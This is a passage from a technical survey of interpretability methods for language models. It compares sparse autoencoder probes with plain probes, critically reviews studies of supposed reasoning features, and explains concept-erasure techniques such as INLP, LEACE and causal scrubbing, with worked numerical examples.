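For each task, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and took the activation at the last token of each. They used an SAE from Gemma Scope to convert it into feature strengths, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this classifier with five ordinary ones, including logistic regression, that used the activation itself.

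They then simulated a researcher who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and tests it on new examples. With plenty of data, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would have done slightly worse on average than without the option of SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when they cut the data to as few as two examples or made one label rare. When they corrupted some of the labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

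SAE probes also often performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fit the examples it was based on but was too broad, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

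Earlier work had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it. SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. But the ordinary probes in the second comparison still read only a single position. When they could also read the whole text, through an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks.

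One result did favour the SAE. In CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the panel much more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Logistic regression learns from the labels, including the wrong ones, but the SAE learned its feature without them, so the wrong labels had less chance to affect it.

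A researcher who wants to know whether A is 7, and can label the examples, should therefore begin with a plain probe. An SAE is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which labels to try. Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as only one piece of evidence about SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might improve a probe only slightly.

### Choosing features by contrast

To find features of reasoning, researchers usually run a model on two collections of text, one with chains of thought and one without, and look for features that are stronger in the first. A common measure of the difference is Cohen's $d$:

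$$d = \frac{\text{average strength on reasoning} - \text{average strength on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning and 1 on other text, and the standard deviation is 2 in both, then $d = 1$. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) instead compared how often words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, including its reasoning, and in plain solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that were far more common in the reasoning and fairly rare in books, and took these words to mark moments of uncertainty, reflection or exploration.

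They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model with reasoning abilities, and gave each feature $i$ a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = r_i\,H_i^{0.7} - o_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the feature's share of the total strength of all features on the ten words, and $o_i$ is its share on all other tokens. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one of them and 1 if it responds equally to all.

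Suppose a feature has a 2% share on the reasoning words and 0.5% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015. If it responds equally to only two of them, $H_i$ is about 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.004. If it responds to just one, the score is −0.005. The formula therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects all ten would score very well.

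The researchers examined the 100 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 30. They steered the model with some of these by adding a feature's direction to the activations at twice its highest observed strength. The table shows their benchmark results for four features. The brackets give the average number of tokens the model wrote before its final answer. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems.

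| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% (12,000) | 91.0% (3,700) | 54.0% (7,900) |
| 15136 | 60.0% (13,800) | 89.6% (4,300) | 50.5% (8,900) |
| 17456 | 50.0% (14,200) | 93.0% (4,200) | 53.0% (8,700) |
| 46379 | 53.3% (15,500) | 92.4% (4,400) | 55.5% (9,000) |
| 62777 | 56.6% (12,900) | 93.0% (4,100) | 48.5% (8,300) |

Steering made the reasoning longer in every case, but its effect on accuracy is much less clear. Only feature 46379 improved all three scores, and its gains were small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise from 46.6% to 53.3% is two more correct answers. The other three features reduced accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The table's only baseline is no steering, so it doesn't show whether steering an unrelated feature that made the model write more would have done as well.

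In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Galichin and colleagues report that steering raised performance by 2.2% and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%. They also report evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities. This could be because the features drive reasoning, or because they respond to a way of writing that only those models have learned.

The steered models' output fits the second explanation at least as well. When the researchers weakened feature 15136, the model solved a problem about collecting coins on a grid with a short, direct description of the method. When they strengthened it, the model proposed the same method, wrote "But wait", considered an alternative and rejected it. The feature clearly influences how much the model deliberates in writing, but this example doesn't show whether it helps the model find the solution.

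### Ordinary text that activates the same features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features by looking for text that would make them respond wrongly. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on ordinary text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, and to stay active on paraphrased reasoning.

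They examined 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts, and selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$ in each. The models included the DeepSeek-R1 model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same SAE. But this wasn't a direct retest of the earlier 30 features, which had been selected by ReasonScore.

For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was strongest and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several ways of doing this, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a short phrase together with the words that usually preceded it. They classified each feature by the largest increase that any of these produced. These are the results for three of the configurations, all using worked mathematics problems as the reasoning text:

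| Model and layer | Large increase | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Ma and colleagues' headline figure, that between 45% and 90% of the features became more active after the insertion, counts increases with a $d$ as low as 0.2. An increase that small explains little about a feature that separates reasoning from other text with a $d$ near 0.9. Between 23% and 66% of the features had large increases. On average, though, inserting a few words often had about as much effect as an actual chain of thought. Across configurations, the average $d$ from inserting tokens was between 0.52 and 1.47, while the average $d$ between real reasoning and ordinary text was between 0.68 and 1.04.

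The remaining features hardly responded to inserted tokens. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 of them from each configuration, along with passages that activated each one. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, then wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and succeeded if the feature reached at least half its highest strength on the original reasoning. The second kind reworded passages that had strongly activated the feature, and succeeded if the feature's strength fell below 5% of that same maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind.

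None of the 248 features tested in this way met the criteria. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as false leads. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

The result is strong evidence against calling any of these features a detector of reasoning as such. But the standard is very demanding. If a few failures are enough to reject a feature, and the search looks only for failures, it might reject almost any feature. The "living room" feature would fail a test that allowed translation into French, although it plainly has something to do with living rooms. Since no feature passed, we also can't tell whether the test would accept a feature that does detect reasoning.

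A feature that responds to "wait" might still represent reasoning. If the word makes the model prepare to reconsider what came before, a feature that represents reconsidering should become active, even in a text about gardening. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a real part of reasoning. Their texts were also only 64 tokens long, which is too short to show a feature that follows an argument over several paragraphs.

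Finally, they steered Gemma 3 12B with three of its top features. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 33.3% with the third. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but the first two were large. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. None of the three features improved a score. Strengthening them affected the model but didn't make it reason better.

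### Why sparsity may favour a repeated phrase

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that all reasoning has one thing in common, such as a recurring phrase, and that everything else about it varies from case to case. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$x = a\,v + b\,g$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction for the phrase and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They then give the SAE an ideal dictionary with one feature for each direction, so that only the pressure for sparsity can cause any loss.

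With the penalty on total strength, each feature loses $\beta/2$, as in the earlier example where 5 became 4.5. Let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, so that the phrase and the variation are equally large overall, and let $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The phrase has strength 1 and keeps 0.7. The variation is divided among 100 features with a typical strength of 0.1 each, and nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.3 and vanish. The average squared strength that survives from the variation is at most

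$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\beta\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

In this example $u = 3$, and the formula gives 0.003. The SAE keeps 49% of the phrase's squared strength and at most 0.3% of the variation's.

A top-k SAE has a similar bias. It keeps the phrase whenever the phrase is among the $k$ strongest features, but on average it keeps at most a fraction $\frac{k}{n}(2\ln 2n + 2)$ of the variation. For $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 17%.

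The argument assumes that the variation is spread evenly over many directions, which no dictionary can represent with a few features. The content of real reasoning may not be spread this way. A step that works out 3 + 4 = 7 may involve only a few things, such as the variable A, an addition and the number 7. If each has its own direction, an SAE could represent the step with a few features, and the next step with a few different ones. Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and as a motivation for their experiments.

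On this reading, the argument casts doubt on whether any single feature will be active whenever a model reasons, but much less on whether a feature could represent one particular result.

### When the formatting disappears as well

Suppressing a feature might be a better test than strengthening it, because a model that needs the feature should reason worse without it. Cheng and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model either writes out its thinking before the solution or, when the researchers force it to leave the thinking empty, writes the solution straight away.

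Cheng and colleagues trained one SAE for each mode on activations from layer 13. In the thinking mode, the most active features had slightly lower average activations but higher peaks than in the other mode. The strongest, feature 4416, peaked at around 73 to 75 on both easy and hard problems. They conclude that thinking relies on a small set of intensely active features. This comparison needs caution, because the two SAEs were trained separately, on different amounts of text and with different settings, so their activation strengths aren't on a common scale.

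The suppression test reduced the three features with the greatest total strength in the thinking mode, one at a time, and only while the model wrote its thinking.

| Change after suppressing | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
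| Mathematical formatting (LaTeX), per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still given in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning and formatting are closely connected and that the same features support both. The model also wrote more when they suppressed a feature, which they interpret as compensation.

A simpler explanation is that the model broke down. Its output became up to five times longer and much more repetitive, and a model stuck in its thinking may never reach the boxed answer. The three features were the most active in the dictionary, so much of what the model does at this layer may depend on them, whether or not it involves reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to suppress other very active features, such as those for punctuation or formatting, and check whether the output becomes similarly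 long and repetitive.

None of the researchers' six measures tested whether the answer was right, but measuring accuracy would also have been misleading. Automatic graders for mathematics commonly look for a boxed answer and mark a solution wrong if there isn't one. With such a grader, a model that solved every problem but could no longer box its answers would score zero. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed reasoning, unless someone also checks that the model can still write fluent text and state an answer.

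### Features of whole steps

An ordinary SAE analyses one token at a time, but a step in an argument usually takes a sentence. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that encodes a complete step. Its encoder is a small language model that condenses the question, the earlier steps and the current step into one vector, which a further layer turns into a list of feature strengths. The decoder is another small language model, trained to reproduce the text of the current step from the question, the earlier steps and the features.

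Because the decoder already has access to the earlier steps, the features only have to encode new information. In the running example, after "A = 3 + 4 = 7", the features for the next step wouldn't need to repeat the 7. They could just indicate that the model adds 5 to A.

To check this, the researchers decoded the features of one step in the context of a different problem. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original problem on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were between 4.9 and 5. In another case, exchanging the features that differed between two solutions changed the order of operations, while altering their shared features changed only the wording.

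Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. For comparison, they used features from an ordinary SAE, combined across all the tokens in the step by another network. The table shows the better of their two models for each measure.

| | Guessing from averages | Ordinary SAE, combined over the step | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? School mathematics | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
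| Is the step correct? Harder mathematics | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Does the step follow logically? Harder mathematics | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| Average error in predicted length, school mathematics | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.0 |

The near-perfect prediction of length is unsurprising, since the decoder needs that information to reproduce the step. The result for correctness is more interesting but less consistent, because the ordinary SAE did slightly better on the harder problems. The researchers say that a linear probe can read these properties, but the classifier they describe is a three-layer network, which might itself compute some of what it predicts about the step.

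They conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct before writing it. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the encoder reads the finished step. The encoder is also a separate network, which the researchers made by further training an existing model for this task. Its features describe the text of a chain of thought, perhaps very well, but they aren't a decomposition of the activations of the model that wrote it, so deleting one wouldn't show what that model uses.

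The features are also far less sparse than in an ordinary SAE. On average, 16% to 29% of them were active on each step, compared with well under 1% in Qwen-Scope. They may still be useful. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B generate 16 solutions to each school mathematics problem, then took a vote that gave more weight to solutions whose steps looked correct. This raised accuracy to 19.4%, from 16.6% with an ordinary majority vote.

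### Features of style and features of values

"Reasoning feature" can mean a feature that is active when a model's writing sounds like reasoning, such as when it expresses doubt, checks something or announces a plan. It can also mean a feature that represents something the model has worked out, such as the 7 in "A = 3 + 4 = 7".

Nearly all the evidence about reasoning from ordinary SAEs concerns its style. Galichin and colleagues began with a list of words. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with web text. A feature for the number 7 would have been unlikely to reach their top 100, because most reasoning doesn't involve a 7 and plenty of other text does. Even if selected, it would have failed their tests, which measure whether a feature is active on reasoning in general. Cheng and colleagues' feature 4416 was strong in the middle of calculations such as "8.97 squared is about 80.4609", but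 also on "Wait, let's see", so it seems to accompany working something out rather than any particular result.

The falsification study therefore doesn't show that SAEs fail to capture intermediate results. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information relevant to reasoning might be spread over many features or take a form that no single feature represents.

To find features for values, researchers need a different contrast. They could generate thousands of problems with the same layout, as Kudo and colleagues did for their probes, and compare those in which A is 7 with those in which it isn't. Both groups would contain the same phrases equally often, so differences in style couldn't separate them. The 7 should come from different calculations, such as 3 + 4 and 9 − 2, or the search might find a feature for one of the inputs. As with probes, the search should also include positions where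 the model isn't about to write "7". Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a probe would probably detect the value at least as well as an SAE. The SAE might still be worth using if it assigned the value and the upcoming word to separate features, since a researcher could then remove one and leave the other.

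## How is information removed from activations, and when is it gone?

Once a probe or an SAE has located the 7 at an equals sign, a researcher can try to delete it and check whether the model still answers 12. The edited activation should no longer depend on the value of A, but should otherwise stay the same. In practice, an edit can leave traces of the value or remove other information too. The researcher can conclude little from the model's answer without knowing how much of each occurred.

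### Projecting out a probe's direction

The simplest edit subtracts the part of the activation $x$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Every edited activation has a dot product of zero with $w$, so this probe can no longer distinguish 7 from 8, but a new probe may still be able to. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances 4 and 1, and the average for A = 7 exceeds the average for A = 8 by (2, 1). If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the most accurate linear classifier has the direction (0.5, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier first entry. Projecting out that direction changes the difference between the averages from (2, 1) to (1.2, −0.6), and a new probe can use this remaining difference to distinguish 7 from 8.

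Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, and trains another on what remains, until a new probe does no better than guessing. In the two-entry example, the second round removes the only direction left, so none of the activation remains.

Elazar and colleagues used INLP in 2021 for a test called amnesic probing. They erased information such as parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at filling in missing words. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment in *LEACE* (2023). Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions at a layer, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. After such a large deletion, a drop in BERT's performance is weak evidence that it relied on parts of speech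 in particular.

### Erasing every linear trace in one step

Belrose and colleagues proposed a method that changes the activations less, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. Because a probe is linear, its average score over the activations with a given label equals its score on their average. If the label averages are equal, the probe's average score is therefore the same for every label. Its scores can still vary between activations, but under the usual convex losses that variation can't lower the average loss. If the label averages differ, some probe can beat a constant guess.

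Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the linear one, with a constant offset, that changes the activations least, as measured by the expected squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu), \qquad W = \left(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\right)^{+}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the activations, and $^{+}$ denotes the inverse, or its nearest equivalent when no inverse exists. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, by projecting onto the space spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and labels. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

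In the example, $W$ halves the first entry and leaves the second alone, which turns the difference (2, 1) into (1, 1). Projecting onto (1, 1) and undoing the rescaling gives

$$W^{+}PW = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a centred activation $(x_1, x_2)$, this subtracts $(0.5x_1 + x_2)$ times (1, 0.5). LEACE therefore measures the value along the accurate classifier's direction, (0.5, 1), and subtracts it along the difference between the averages. If 7 and 8 are equally common, the centred averages are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and LEACE moves both to (0, 0).

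The variance of $0.5x_1 + x_2$ is 2 and the squared length of (1, 0.5) is 1.25, so the expected squared change is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Ordinary projection along (2, 1) also equalises the averages, but its expected squared change is (4 × 4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.4.

| Edit to the centred activations | Difference between averages afterwards | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the classifier's direction, (0.5, 1) | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.6 |
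| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 5.0 |
| Project out the difference, (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 3.4 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 2.5 |

With ten possible digits, LEACE removes at most nine directions. For the 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17. Its effect on BERT's predictions was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas INLP's was greatest at layer 6. Linear probes identified parts of speech best in earlier layers. A researcher relying on INLP would have been wrong about the depth at which BERT uses parts of speech, probably because INLP also deleted other information.

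### Scrubbing every layer

The next layer can restore a value that was erased at the previous one. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations, edit those activations, and pass them to the second layer. They then fit a new eraser to the second layer's output and repeat the process through the remaining layers.

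Erasers that are all fitted on the unedited model can fail when switched on together, because each edit changes what the later layers compute. Suppose the averages for 7 and 8 at layer 20 differ by (2, 1) in the unedited model, so the eraser there is the one worked out above. Once the layer 19 eraser is on, they might differ by (0, 1) instead. The old layer 20 eraser turns that difference into (−1, 0.5), which is slightly longer than (0, 1), so a probe can still read the value.

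Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. The table gives the loss for four of them in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier erasure method that ignores correlations between the entries of an activation.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Same number of random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
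| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

They conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. The LEACE figures may be exaggerated too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies, so the scrub must have damaged something else or produced activations that later layers couldn't handle.

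Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied the same procedure to a small transformer trained to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in the training sentences, but described indirect objects in the test, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The model got 47.0% of the translations and 55.3% of the formulas right. The researchers then trained a mask on other sentences of the new type to switch off parts of the network, and found a subnetwork that scored above 91% on both tasks.

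Scrubbing the boundaries between phrases reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero on both tasks. Scrubbing grammatical dependencies, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, did the same for formulas but not for translations. Kumon and Yanaka counted only exact matches as correct, so general damage to the output would also have produced scores near zero. The translation result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that scrubbing every layer doesn't automatically break the model.

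### Subtracting sparse autoencoder features

An SAE offers another way to delete a value. The researcher chooses a set $S$ of features, sets their strengths to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back the error $x - \hat{x}$ that the SAE made on the original activation. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes this procedure, which ensures that the edit changes only the chosen features. The result is the same as subtracting them directly:

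$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. In the earlier example of a four-feature SAE, deleting feature 1 turns the activation (3.1, 3.9, 2) into (0.112, −0.084, 2). The two small entries belong to feature 4, which was too weak for the SAE to keep, and any trace of the value there survives.

To choose which features to remove, researchers can train a probe for the concept and rank the features by their contribution to its output. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) calculates this score by multiplying the dot product of the feature's direction and the probe's direction by the difference in the feature's average strength with and without the concept. A feature with a dot product of 0.5 and average strengths of 3 with the concept and 1 without it would score 1.

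Even the best-ranked feature may miss some cases. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and fail on the rest because other features represent the first letter instead. Training for sparsity encourages this whenever one concept implies another. If an SAE had a feature for "3 + 4", it could activate one fewer feature by leaving "the value is 7" inactive on that sum. Deleting the feature for 7 would then have no effect on that sum.

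### Benchmarks for SAE erasure

The 2024 study introduced two tests of how cleanly SAE features separate concepts. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it can use gender as a cue for profession. They delete the features most associated with gender, then test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that they recover:

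$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If deleting the features raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is (80 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 0.57. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researchers train a probe for each of several classes, then delete the features for one class. The TPP score is the drop in accuracy for that class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes.

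Karvonen and colleagues deleted up to 50 features from activations of Gemma 2 2B and found that top-k SAEs and another newer type beat the original design on both tests. Scores generally improved as the SAEs trained. *SAEBench* extended the comparison to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other types got worse at SCR as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when the researchers varied how many features they deleted. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split a concept into too many pieces. They also report that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

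*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on both SCR and TPP. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and added a perfect SAE that returned the true features. On SCR with ten features deleted, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to score worse (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64). TPP scores with ten features deleted had almost no correlation with true quality. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when 500 features were deleted.

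Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* later used both. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend only on these tests, because they also did best on RAVEL. RAVEL checks, for example, whether editing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Chanin found RAVEL's overall score far more repeatable than those of SCR or TPP.

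SCR and TPP also don't retrain their probes after deleting the features, and better measurement wouldn't fix this limitation. They show how much the deletion disturbs an existing classifier, but a newly trained one might immediately find gender again.

### Zeros, averages and other people's activations

Ablation can also replace a whole activation, or the output of one attention head, which doesn't require finding a direction. Zero ablation sets every entry to zero, mean ablation substitutes the average over many inputs, and resampling ablation substitutes the activation from another input.

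Suppose one activation entry is 10 when A is 7 and 12 when A is 8. Replacing it with zero puts it far outside its normal range, so later layers may behave abnormally whether or not they need A. Replacing it with the average, 11, keeps it closer to that range, but the model never produces that value either. Resampling inserts 10 or 12, which the model does produce, but it also inserts a specific and possibly false value of A, which may be inconsistent with the rest of the activations.

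Erasing a value and replacing it test different things. A always has some value in these problems, so erasing it puts the model in a situation it never normally encounters. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a concept as the change in a model's output when the concept changes from one value to another and everything downstream of it in the text changes accordingly. By that standard, replacing 7 with 8 and getting 13 is more informative than erasing 7 and getting a wrong answer, because damage to the activations could easily cause an error but would rarely produce 13.

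### Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing keeps the information that a researcher hypothesizes is important and replaces everything else, which is almost the opposite of concept scrubbing. If the activation at an equals sign matters only because it holds the value 7, then replacing it with the activation from "9 − 2 =" should leave the answer at 12.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Each problem listed the links of a tree with 16 numbered points, and the model had to write the path from the root to a goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers suspected that it worked backwards from the goal. Its first layer stored each link at one token position and copied the goal to the last position. Each later layer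 then climbed one level up the tree.

If so, the attention head in layer $\ell$ should write down the point $\ell - 1$ links above the goal. The researchers replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point in that place. They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

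Each $L$ is a loss, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss from giving every token the same probability. If the losses are 0.2 after scrubbing, 2.5 for random guessing and 0.1 for the original model, the score is 2.3/2.4, or about 96%. For paths of up to five links, the score was close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis failed for the last two layers.

A high score alone doesn't prove that the model uses the point, because any replacement would preserve performance if the head did nothing. Performance also needs to fall when a researcher swaps in outputs from trees that don't share the point.

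On longer paths, the model stored parts of the route at tokens such as commas, whose own content was no longer needed. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. A probe could read the partial routes after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 93% (F1 accounts for both missed and false detections). Replacing the activations at these tokens had no effect for paths of up to four links, little effect for paths of five, and a significant effect for longer ones. Scrubbing only the positions that name the relevant points would have missed these partial routes.

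### Unchanged answers and changed answers

If the model still answers 12 after a researcher erases 7 with LEACE, the value may remain in a form that no linear probe can read. In the earlier example, where the signs of two entries showed whether A was odd, LEACE would change nothing because the averages for odd and even were already equal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a value from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arise.

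*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) measured how much information about a concept remains in activations after erasure with LEACE. It used a ratio that equals 1 when none remains, and the average across its datasets and models was 0.64. The paper can't determine whether the remaining information survived because the concept was stored nonlinearly or because LEACE had followed misleading correlations in the data.

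Linear traces of erased information can also reappear within a smaller group. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for a set of biographies. Before erasure, a classifier that predicted professions recognised them at different rates for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations. LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women overall, but not necessarily among nurses alone. Similarly, a probe might fail to read A across all problems but succeed among those with the same value of B.

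The model can also recover the value after it has been successfully erased. A later layer may add 3 and 4 again, or copy the 7 from another position. Karvonen and colleagues note that deleting features at a word's position stops having any effect in late layers, because the model has already moved the information to the last position. In a reasoning run, the model can recover the value from the "7" it has written.

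A wrong answer after the edit can be equally misleading, because other information may share the erased directions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* uses a second ratio to measure how well unrelated information survives LEACE. It averaged 0.83, where 1 would mean no damage. The edited activation may also lie outside the range that later layers can handle, which would make the model fail regardless of what information was removed.

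### Directions that matter only after an edit

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way to get a misleading change. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 when A is 7 and −1 when A is 8, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. The model therefore doesn't use A here.

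Now a researcher patches the direction (1, 1), copying only that part of the activation from a run where A is 8 into a run where A is 7. This moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Because of the patch, a difference in the first entry, which reflects A, changes the second entry, which affects the output. The output changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that this direction carries A. Projecting out (1, 1) also changes the second entry, turning (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

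A search for the direction that changes the output most could easily find such a combination. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. One check is to patch only the part that later layers read. In this example, that part is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that patching a direction is generally untrustworthy, but a direction chosen for its effect on the output still needs to be checked, because nothing in that search rules out combinations like (1, 1).

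### Checks for a sound scrub

A researcher can catch most of these problems with four checks:

- **Train a new probe after the edit.** It needs new problems and should cover later layers and other positions, where the value may have returned. A nonlinear probe can find some of the traces that LEACE isn't designed to remove.
- **Compare with random removals of the same size.** Removing the same number of random directions isn't enough. In an activation with 4,096 entries, 17 random directions contain on average about 0.4% of the total variance, and the directions for a real concept may contain far more. The control should change the activations by the same distance.
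- **Test something unrelated.** A model that has lost only A should still be able to solve a problem without A, write fluently and state an answer in the required form.
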